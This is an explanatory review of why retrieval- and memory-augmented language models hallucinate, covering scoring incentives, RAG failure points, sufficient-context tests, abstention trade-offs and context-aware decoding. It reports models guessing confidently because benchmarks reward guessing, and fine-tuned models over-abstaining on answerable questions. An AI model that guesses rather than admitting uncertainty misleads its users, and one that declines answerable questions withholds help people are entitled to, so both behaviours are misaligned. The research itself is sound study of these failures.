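# Hallucinated and harmful text from language models with retrieval or memory modules: causes, risks and mitigation

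## How external memory is connected to a language model, and what can go wrong

A language model is a neural network, trained on a large body of text, that writes by predicting what comes next. The knowledge it learns in training is stored in the network's weights and ends roughly where the training text ends. Developers therefore often connect the model to an external memory, meaning any store outside the original weights that affects what the model writes. The store may hold a company's documents, a copy of Wikipedia, a second, smaller network, or notes about earlier conversations with a user. External memory usually reduces factual errors, but it also adds new sources of error. A search can miss the right page, the page can be out of date, the model can write something the page does not support, and a note about an earlier conversation can misstate what the user typed.

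### Next-token prediction and guessing

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, then the software picks one, appends it and repeats. This process does not include looking up facts. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a 2026 guide for life scientists, gives this as the reason fluent, confident output can be wrong.

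Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why the wrong output so often takes the form of a crisp, specific answer. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Spelling follows patterns that a network can learn from examples. Birthdays follow none, so a date that the training text mentions once or never leaves the model with a well-formed sentence to finish and no basis for the number. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, their theory predicts wrong dates for at least about 20% of birthdays. The proof compares writing text with sorting text into valid and invalid:

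err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of generated texts that contain an error. The term err_iiv ("is it valid") is the error rate when the model's probabilities are used to tell valid texts from random errors in an even mix of the two. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the subtracted ratio |V|/|E| is tiny. The bound assumes that the training text has no mistakes, and mistakes in real text would push the error rate higher. It applies to the model just after pretraining, when it has been trained only to predict the next token. It does not make false answers inevitable in a finished product, because a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never errs.

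Later training ought to teach models to abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence is missing or inadequate. But most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a random guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to their paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, with 24% right against 22% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

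When errors are penalized, a model can score better by abstaining than by guessing. Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and an abstention scores zero. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds t. With t at 0.75, an error loses three points, and an answer that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average. The follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, tested such scoring on four frontier models with 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The team added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This reduced errors, but it also lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, so a ranking by accuracy would favor the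 model without the safeguard. When the question stated how errors and abstentions would be scored, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models at every penalty. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, worse than if they had abstained on every question.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalize caution. It is weaker evidence that the scores produced the overconfidence, since the experiment changed the prompts and the grading but not the training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) fills part of that gap. It reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced incorrect answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

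Kalai and colleagues point out that when a model is connected to a search engine, right-or-wrong grading still favors guessing whenever the search fails to yield a confident answer.

### Three ways to attach a store

Take an invented question: when does the public library in a certain small town close on Saturdays? The true answer is 5 p.m.

**Retrieved text in the input.** Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches text from a store and places it in the model's input before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. The first step is to cut the documents into chunks, which are passages short enough to search and to fit into the input. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) instead used about 20.5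 million whole paragraphs.

The retriever picks chunks for a question. A sparse retriever, such as BM25, matches keywords. A dense retriever uses an encoder network to turn the question and each chunk into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and takes the chunks whose embeddings best match the question's. The encoder is trained so that a question and the passages that answer it get closely matching embeddings. The survey *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that hybrids of the two often do better than either alone, because keyword matching misses paraphrases. Many systems also rewrite the question before the search or re-sort the results after it.

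An and colleagues write the pipeline in a form that comes down to two lines:

D = {d₁, …, d_k} = R(q)

r = G(instruction, D, q)

The retriever R takes the query q and returns the k most relevant documents, D. The language model G then generates the response r from a single input that combines an instruction, those documents and the query. For the library question, D might be five chunks from the town's website, one of which reads "Saturday 10–5", and r would be "The library closes at 5 p.m."

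Each symbol marks a point where the pipeline can fail. The website may not list the hours at all. If the text is split between the heading "Summer timetable" and the hours below it, the chunk with the hours will misinform anyone who asks in winter. The retriever may rank the next town's library higher. Even if D contains the right line, G may generate something else, because the knowledge in its weights still affects the output and the instruction to use only the documents is just more text in the input. The simple pipeline also searches only once, before G generates any text, so G cannot search again for a missing page. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, an overview of the field, describe newer "agentic" systems, in which the model decides when to search again and with what query. This can correct a poor first search, but an error at one step can also carry into the next.

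**A module inside or beside the network.** A plug-in memory module is a separately built component that developers attach to a trained model without changing the model's weights or its input. Some memory designs act on the network's internal computation. In Memorizing Transformers, for instance, the network uses stored internal representations of earlier tokens as it processes the current ones. Other designs adjust the output probabilities. kNN-LM, an early example, searches at every step for stored contexts that resemble the current one and raises the probability of the tokens that followed them. MLP Memory and Memory Decoder replace this search with a small network trained to reproduce its result.

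*From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) describes ResMem, a memory module of about 1.5 billion parameters for a model of 7 billion. During training, one copy of the frozen model has retrieved passages in its input and a second copy does not. The module learns to correct the second copy's predictions to match the first's. After training, the system no longer needs to search for passages or include them in its input.

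Such a module changes the model's next-token probabilities without adding retrieved text to the prompt. After "The library closes at", the base model might give "6" the highest probability because it is a common closing time, and a module trained on the town's web pages would shift probability toward "5". If the base model already favors the right token but the module strongly favors a wrong one, the combined prediction can become wrong, depending on how the designers weight the two. Unlike a RAG system, the module leaves no record of the text behind an answer, so a reader can check the answer only against real-world facts or the documents used in training.

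**Notes from past interactions.** Conversation memory consists of short notes that a system extracts from earlier exchanges, stores, updates and later puts back into the input. Mishra and colleagues describe the common version as RAG over the system's own history, in which the system stores past experiences as embeddings and retrieves the relevant ones when a new request arrives. In ordinary RAG, the retrieved text might be opening hours written by a town clerk, whereas in conversation memory a language model writes the notes. Suppose the user mentioned in May that the library shut at four one Saturday for a staff party, and the model shortened this to "Library closes at 4 p.m. on Saturdays". In September the retriever finds the right note and the model repeats it faithfully, but the answer is wrong because the note left out that the early closing was for a single Saturday.

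### False, unsupported and harmful answers

The September answer shows why we need to distinguish factual errors from unsupported claims. A factual error is a false statement. An unsupported claim is one that the supplied text does not back, whether or not it is true. A grounded answer makes only claims that the supplied text backs, so it can still contain factual errors if that text is wrong.

Suppose the library closes at 5 p.m. on Saturday, but the retriever returns only its weekday hours, "Monday to Friday, 9–5". If the model answers that the library closes at 5 p.m. on Saturday, the answer is true, but the retrieved text doesn't support it. If the retriever instead returns last year's page, which lists "Saturday 10–6", and the model answers 6 p.m., the answer matches its source but is false. A checker that compares answers with sources would reject the first answer and accept the second,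 while a checker that uses a list of correct answers would do the opposite.

Lewis and colleagues found the first case in their own results. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. Some of these answers must have drawn on learned knowledge. Others may have relied on clues in the documents, so the 11.8% may overstate how often the system was right without their support.

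A harmful answer is one that a stated safety policy prohibits, and it can still be true and grounded. If someone asks how to disable the library's burglar alarm and the system replies with accurate steps from the manufacturer's manual, the answer is true and grounded but harmful under most such policies. Better retrieval would increase the harm by making the instructions more useful to a burglar.

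The word "hallucination" has covered several of these failures. According to Li and colleagues, it entered the field through research on automatic summaries, where it meant content unfaithful to the source document. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include content that is incorrect, self-contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. Under that definition, both the lucky 5 p.m. and last year's 6 p.m. could count. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes factuality errors, which conflict with real-world facts, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied text or instructions. The most useful working definition is fluent generated content that is false or unsupported, provided that writers specify which of the two each figure counts.

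### How researchers measure the failures

Human judgment is the oldest method. Lewis and colleagues showed evaluators 452 pairs of generated quiz questions, with one question in each pair from a model with retrieval and the other from a model without. The evaluators found the retrieval model's question more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other model's in 7.1%. These percentages compare the two models but don't measure the error rate of either.

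Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so many studies use software to evaluate responses. Exact matching compares the answer with a list of accepted ones, so it marks a correct answer wrong if the list lacks that spelling or synonym. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns that a failed match does not by itself establish a hallucination. A second language model can act as judge and tolerate paraphrase, but Kalai and colleagues note that such judges occasionally accept a confident wrong answer. An and colleagues used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to label responses as safe or unsafe. Because Llama Guard 2 was trained mainly on responses, they added a second model to label retrieved documents, and counted a document as unsafe only if both models labeled it unsafe.

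Recognition tests give the model a finished statement or answer to label, for example as hallucinated or not. HaluEval, a common benchmark in research on memory modules, works this way. A good score shows that a model can spot errors in someone else's text, but it doesn't measure how often the model makes errors in its own. The inequality above suggests that writing is the harder task.

Measured hallucination rates depend at least as much on the choice of questions as on the scoring method. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, a 2026 study, gave 57 models made-up names of bacteria and allowed "NA" as a reply. It counted any classification of a nonexistent species as a hallucination, and rates ranged from 0.5% to 92%. A program that always replied "NA" would have had a rate of zero. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026)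 defines hallucination as answering when the model should have abstained. In its test of 100 questions without supporting text, any answer counted as a hallucination, even if it was correct, and an unmodified model had a hallucination rate of 100%.

Even on one test, error rates can differ greatly depending on whether they count all questions or only those the model answered. In OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, the newer model was wrong on 26% of all questions and the older one on 75%. Among the questions each model answered, the error rates were about 54% and 76%, a much smaller gap.

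*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences to check how widespread the confusion is. Only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error, and 23% treated detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought research should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

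Kim and colleagues propose a test that rephrases each question many times. If any rephrasing gets the right answer, the original error is a "semantic illusion", meaning the model had the fact but misapplied it. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, the error is a "confabulation". If the model never answers correctly but admits doubt in at least one version, the test counts this as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination. They applied the test to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, without retrieval. Confabulations made up 36% of the errors when the instructions required an answer, and 4% when one added instruction allowed "I don't know". Expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

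Part of that drop follows from the labeling rule, which removes a question from the confabulation group if the model admits doubt even once, under any phrasing. The result shows how far one line in the prompt can change a reported rate without changing the model's weights, but not that the two models would abstain reliably in ordinary use. The team also re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations and found that they flagged admissions of doubt more often than confident errors. A detector can therefore appear effective by catching cases in which the user already has a warning.

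The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* gathered 21 sources but did not pool their numbers, because they differed in design, outcome measures and definition of hallucination. Given such differences, a system with a 5% hallucination rate on one test may be as reliable as a system with a 20% rate on another. Comparisons are safest within a single study, where the same grader scores both systems on the same questions.

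## Answering when the retrieved text does not contain the answer

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out that search over embeddings returns its top-ranked passages even when the index does not contain the answer. The model then receives several passages about the right people or products, but no signal that the search failed, such as the miss a web cache reports when it does not hold a requested page.

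### How evidence goes missing

Retrieved text may lack the answer because the document store never contained it. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and found that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer. A store can also contain an outdated answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of how many food allergens must be listed on labels in the United States. The answer has been nine since sesame was added in 2023, so a page saved in 2022 would give eight. An outdated answer is harder to detect than a missing one because the page still contains an answer of the right kind.

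Even when the store holds the answer, the retriever may rank it too low to fetch. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this with 500 questions and 20,958 paragraphs. The search found the right paragraph 72.6% of the time when it fetched two chunks per question, and 83.4% when it fetched five. But the share of answers that exactly matched the accepted answer rose from 45.5% with two chunks to 48.1% with three, then fell to 36.7% with five. The generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small, older model, and the pipeline cut its input off at 512 tokens. Five chunks nearly filled that limit, so a current model might not show the same drop. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, combined keyword search with embeddings and found the target passage more often, fetching it among five passages for 91.0%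 of 700 answerable questions.

Chunking can lose an answer before any search. At Muthyam's smallest setting, 80 tokens per chunk, 23 of the 500 answers were lost because the cuts split them or left them in short end pieces that the pipeline discarded. At 140 tokens, only three were lost. In *Adaptive Chunking* (2026), which tested a complete system, a better choice of chunking method raised the number of questions answered from 49 to 65 of 99 with the same retriever and generator. A common remedy is to let neighboring chunks overlap, so that a sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one of them. However, *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) found that overlap had no measurable benefit and increased the resources needed for indexing.

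For questions about a single contract, giving the model the whole document may work better than retrieving excerpts. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) compares the two methods for numeric answers about credit-card agreements. Accuracy fell from 75.5% with the whole agreement to 72.9% with eight retrieved excerpts, mainly because the excerpts left out contract terms.

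Some questions need facts from two places. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, give the example of an employee who asks for the specifications of the server in Project X. The project files contain only the server's ID, and the specifications are in another database. A single search on the employee's words finds the project files but not the specifications.

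### The sufficient-context test

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to separate wrong RAG answers caused by text that lacks the answer from those caused by a model that fails to use text that has it. They define a question as having sufficient context if and only if some answer to it is plausible given the information in the retrieved text. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali's train trip from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

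The sufficient context test does not require knowing the correct answer, so a system can apply it to live questions. For the same reason, it cannot detect false text. The allergen page from 2022, for example, passes the test because it supports the answer "eight", even though that answer is now out of date.

Human annotators labeled 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels. Joren and colleagues then compared how five models responded to the 63 pairs with sufficient context and the 52 without (all figures are percentages):

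| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
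| Gemma 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Even with sufficient context, four of the five models were wrong on at least 12.7% of the questions, so perfect retrieval would not eliminate errors. When the context was insufficient, every model abstained on at least half the questions but still answered between 15.4% and 40.4% of them incorrectly. One question changes a model's rates on these insufficient-context questions by about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

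On three larger question sets, the largest models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions for which the retrieved text was insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions, which can be guessed correctly half the time. For others, the text provided one step of the reasoning and the model filled in the rest from its training. Joren and colleagues think facts learned in training explain most of these correct answers.

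A system that abstained whenever the retrieved text was insufficient would discard many right answers. Selective answering instead combines two signals. A smaller model labels the text as sufficient or insufficient, and the answering model estimates the probability that its own answer is right. A logistic regression uses both to predict the risk that the answer is wrong, and the system abstains when that risk is above a chosen level. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of right answers by 2–10%. For Gemma on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, the gain over using the model's confidence alone exceeded 10% at the strictest settings. On MuSiQue, whose questions each combine several facts, Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time and adding the sufficiency label did not help.

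Mistral 7B abstained less often after fine-tuning on 2,000 MuSiQue examples, even though "I don't know" replaced the answer in 400 examples that lacked sufficient context. Abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. A version trained without the "I don't know" examples never abstained, so those examples prevented only a small part of the drop in abstentions.

### Near misses and repeated searches

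Newer tests suggest that the failure rate depends heavily on how close the retrieved text comes to answering the question. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The documents in their tests were related to the question but did not fully answer it. For "When was *Parasite*'s director born?", the model might receive the passage that names Bong Joon-ho as the director, but not the one that gives his year of birth. Other questions were about the passage provided but could not be answered from it. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence.

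Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, got a very different result from three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. With a similar instruction, they answered at most 1% of the questions whose evidence was missing, although the instruction worked poorly against false passages, which appear to contain an answer. The results may differ because Setiawan removed every passage with the answer, whereas Chen and colleagues often left part of the evidence in place. Another possible reason is that Setiawan required an explicit choice between "answer" and "abstain" in every output. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) offers some support for the first explanation. With the supporting passages removed from legal questions, models correctly refused 95.0% of the time when the remaining text was random, but less often when a search had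 selected text on a similar topic. Real retrievers also select text this way, so tests with random text make models look more cautious than they will be in use.

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models on a copy of a wiki about the video game *Minecraft*, frozen at March 31, 2025. They generated 300 questions about features that the wiki documented later, such as the protection that copper horse armor provides. A response counted as correct only if it acknowledged that the information was missing. Averaged over all models and settings, models did this on 17.1% of the questions without retrieval and 56.4% with one search. Another 32.4% of responses without retrieval and 13.8% with one search denied that the item existed. Qwen3 32B, for example, said that copper horse armor provides zero protection points because it was "not a recognized item in the game". Larger models were more accurate on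 answerable questions but did not correctly abstain more often.

Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. This does not necessarily conflict with the results of Thakur and colleagues, who counted abstentions only where abstaining was correct, because Joren and colleagues' figures cover all questions, including those that retrieval made answerable. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The second figure covers only questions for which the retrieved text was insufficient. Those questions may be harder, so the comparison probably overstates the harm done by the text itself.

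When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of search after the first, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about the Sulfur Cube, a creature missing from the frozen wiki. After further searches, it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra text from that of the follow-up queries.

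Google's system, described by Rashtchian and Juan in 2026, adds a sufficiency check to repeated searches. The check compares the question with the retrieved text and a draft answer, then lists what is missing to guide the next query. The system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly, even when it first had to choose among four document collections. Google ran this test on its own product and measured accuracy on questions with known answers. The result is good evidence that repeated searches can find scattered facts, but it doesn't show that the system will stop when the documents don't contain the answer.

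All these rates also depend on correct labels. Many tests label a question unanswerable whenever the search misses the document that annotators marked as the source. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) found that the other retrieved documents often contained the answer. They did in 28% of these cases with the weakest of four retrievers and 72% with the strongest. A test that labels questions this way will count many supported answers as failures, especially with a strong retriever.

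### Questions that the text covers only in part

A doctor might ask about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions when the search finds only the first two. The best response answers those two parts and abstains on the third, even though the context is insufficient for the question as a whole. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, November 2026) reports a pilot study that scored each part separately. The study used 30 cases, each with a three-part question and reference text that covered one, two or all three parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every case five times.

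When the prompt supplied the text without saying how to use it, Claude made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the text did not cover, and Llama about 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence instructing the models to answer only from the text and to say when it did not cover a part. The rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. A small drawback was that Llama left 7% of the covered parts unanswered, up from 1%.

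In most of the remaining errors, the response overstated what its source said. For example, the text said that many job sites prohibit bots, but the response to a question about using a bot was simply "no". In another case, the text said that most programs require an English score of 6.5, but the response gave 6.5 as the required score. The measured rate of such errors depends on the judge. Claude Haiku found added claims in 2% of the covered parts of its own answers, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% of the same parts.

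When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge, the added sentence lowered the rate of unsupported claims about parts the retrieved text did not cover from 85% to 2% for Claude Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama, so the benefit does not depend on a lenient judge. The exact rates are tentative because the test used two models and one person wrote the cases.

### A test of three commercial products

In August 2026, do Rosario and colleagues tested three complete products, one each from OpenAI, Google and their own employer, CustomGPT.ai. Each product received the same 1,000 documents and answered the same 1,000 questions three times. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered the questions without retrieval.

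Retrieval had the largest effect, cutting wrong answers from about 56% to 2–3%. When the products answered, they were right 97.0% to 98.0% of the time. The products differed far more on the 18 questions whose answers were missing from the store. Each was asked three times, and of these 54 trials, CustomGPT.ai answered 9 (16.7%), OpenAI 12 (22.2%) and Google's Gemini product 53 (98.1%).

Many of these answers were true, including 33 of Gemini's 53, because the questions concern public facts that the model could have learned in training, but the store did not support them. Models are much less likely to have learned the contents of a company's private contracts, so Do Rosario and colleagues expect the same behavior to produce more false answers about them, though they did not test this.

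The test also used different prompts for different products. The OpenAI and Gemini products received an instruction to rely on the documents and decline otherwise. CustomGPT.ai's product did not, because its platform does not accept such a message with each request. This difference should have favored its competitors on the unanswerable questions, so it does not explain CustomGPT.ai's low rate.

With only 18 questions, the 95% intervals are also wide, at 9.0% to 28.7% for CustomGPT.ai, 13.2% to 34.9% for OpenAI and 90.2% to 99.7% for Gemini. The real uncertainty is probably greater, since the 54 trials repeat the same 18 questions. Gemini's rate is clearly higher than the other two, but there is not enough data to rank OpenAI against CustomGPT.ai.

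### How sure a system should be before it answers

Do Rosario and colleagues also scored the products under the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues: one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention and a loss of k points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p)

Answering is worthwhile when this is at least zero, the score for abstaining. Multiplying out gives p + kp − k ≥ 0, or p(1 + k) ≥ k, and so

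p ≥ k/(k + 1)

With k = 4, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. With k = 9, the threshold is 90%.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k = 4 points, and abstaining earns 0. A system that answers all of 100 questions and gets 90 right and 10 wrong scores (90 − 4 × 10)/100 = 0.50 per question. A second system gets 78 right and 2 wrong and abstains on 20. It scores higher, at (78 − 4 × 2)/100 = 0.70, although its accuracy is 78% against the first system's 90%. By abstaining, the second system gave up 12 right answers and avoided 8 wrong ones. Only 60% of those 20 answers were right, below the 80% threshold at which answering starts to raise the expected score. If a wrong answer lost 1.5 points, the threshold would be 60% and both systems would score 0.75.

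With a penalty of k = 4, OpenAI's product scored 0.862, Gemini 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai 0.767, while the model without retrieval scored −1.933. Any answer to the 18 unanswerable questions counted as wrong, even a true one, which lowered Gemini's score most. CustomGPT.ai still came last of the three products because it abstained on 11.1% of all questions, compared with 3.3% for OpenAI and almost none for Gemini. Of the four penalties tested, CustomGPT.ai beat Gemini only at k = 9.

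### The cost of abstaining too often

A nurse who gets no answer about a drug has to spend time looking elsewhere, and scoring an abstention as zero ignores this harm. If an abstention loses c points instead, the threshold for answering falls to (k − c)/(k + 1). With k = 4 and c = 1, it drops from 80% to 60%.

Many abstentions happen because the search fails. CustomGPT.ai's product abstained 289 times on questions whose answers were in the store, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned no sources. Abstaining was reasonable in those cases, and the remedy is better retrieval. *Adaptive Chunking* gained its 16 extra answers the same way. In the other 31 cases, the product had sources and still declined.

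An instruction to abstain can also suppress answers when the evidence is present. In Setiawan's test with full evidence, the instruction reduced the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers lost, 45.8% had been right. By the formula above, losing them is still a net gain if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.85 points. The true break-even point may be somewhat higher, because Setiawan scored the answers by exact matching, which can mark correct answers as wrong.

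Training a model to abstain can make it decline far more unanswerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, which was fine-tuned to abstain, correctly declined to answer 89.3% of the unanswerable *Minecraft* questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues tested three such models and found that they balanced declining unanswerable questions with attempting answerable ones no better than the best models without this training.

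Another option is to check the evidence before the model answers. Chen and colleagues built a small checker, RINSE, that takes only the question and the passages as input. It scores whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether the passages together are sufficient. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, it scored the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the much larger GPT-6 Luna and 50% for chance.

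When Chen and colleagues placed the RINSE checker in front of their 12 models, the share of questions answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% when the evidence was insufficient, and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the search fails to find sufficient evidence. If those rates hold and the search fails on 500 of 1,000 questions, the checker prevents about 63 answers based on insufficient evidence and blocks 39 based on sufficient evidence. If the search fails on only 100, it prevents about 13 and blocks about 70.

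## Departing from correct retrieved text, and following false text

A model can give a wrong answer by ignoring a correct passage or by repeating a false one. In an example from *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023), Meta's LLaMA model received a document that listed Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, it answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date. Setiawan tested the opposite case, in which the passage is false. For a question about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", Setiawan replaced the name Tami Lynn in the source passage with Anne Archer. The answer "Anne Archer" is grounded in that passage but false.

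*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "context-memory conflict" for a clash between a model's learned knowledge and the text supplied to it. It distinguishes this from an "intra-memory conflict", in which the training data contained contradictory versions of a fact, for instance because the fact changed over time.

Models do not consistently favor either the supplied text or their learned knowledge. Setiawan describes two earlier results that seem to disagree. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in passages and found that models tended to keep their learned answers. Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models readily adopted a contradictory claim when the passage was coherent and convincing, and attributed the earlier result to crude edits. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) observes that existing remedies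 also lean toward either the supplied text or learned knowledge.

A remedy that makes a model follow its input more closely would help with the World Cup question and make "Anne Archer" more likely. To see when the trade is worthwhile, consider only questions for which the passage and the model's learned answer disagree. Let s be the share of these questions on which the model follows the passage, and q the share on which the passage is right. Let r be the share of learned answers that are right when the passage is false. Then

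accuracy = s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q) × r

Suppose a model follows a share s of its retrieved passages, whether they are right or wrong, and a share q of the passages are right. It answers correctly when it follows a correct passage and wrongly when it departs from one. It answers wrongly when it follows a false passage, and has a chance r of answering correctly when it departs from one. Raising s then improves accuracy only if q is greater than (1 − q) × r. For example, suppose r is 0.8 and a remedy raises s from 0.6 to 0.9. If 90% of the passages are right, accuracy rises from 57% to 82%, but if only 30% are right, it falls from 40% to 33%.

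### Context-aware decoding

Shi and colleagues proposed a remedy of this kind, called context-aware decoding. For each new token, the model computes its predictions twice, once with the retrieved text in the input and once without. The method then favors tokens that the text made more likely:

p(token) ∝ p_with(token) × [p_with(token) / p_without(token)]^α

The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to sum to one. α sets the strength of the adjustment, and zero gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the text contradicted what the model had learned.

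The following invented probabilities show the effect on the World Cup question with α = 1:

| Next token | Without the document | With the document | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "two" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.155 |
| "three" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.795 |
| any other | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

The document makes "three" four times as likely, so its adjusted value is 0.40 × 4 = 1.6. The value for "two" is 0.50 × 0.50/0.80, or about 0.31, and the value for the other tokens stays at 0.10. Dividing each value by their total, about 2.01, gives the last column. Ordinary decoding would have picked "two", but the adjustment changes the answer to "three".

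Now suppose the model has learned the right number, three, but the document wrongly gives four. The arithmetic is the same if "three" replaces "two" in the table and "four" replaces "three". Ordinary decoding would give the right answer, and context-aware decoding would give the wrong one with a probability of about 80%.

The best-known result for context-aware decoding comes from NQ-Swap, which tests whether a model follows false text. NQ-Swap takes questions from Natural Questions, replaces the answer in the source document with a random name of a person, place or other entity, and counts the replacement as correct. Context-aware decoding raised the score of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 9.6% to 37.7%. The model followed the document more often, but outside the test those answers would be false.

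The method also helped the same model when the documents were unaltered. Its accuracy on the original questions rose from 23.8% to 34.0%, and its score for factual consistency in news summaries rose from 76.8 to 87.8. But the accuracy of FLAN-T5 11B, which had seen the Natural Questions data in training, fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, tested the effect of distracting text by writing passages that contained a fact of the right type but not the right answer. One question was when the United States normalized relations with China (January 1, 1979), and the passage mentioned a major announcement in 1978. A model that had answered correctly without the passage changed its answer to 1978 when given it.

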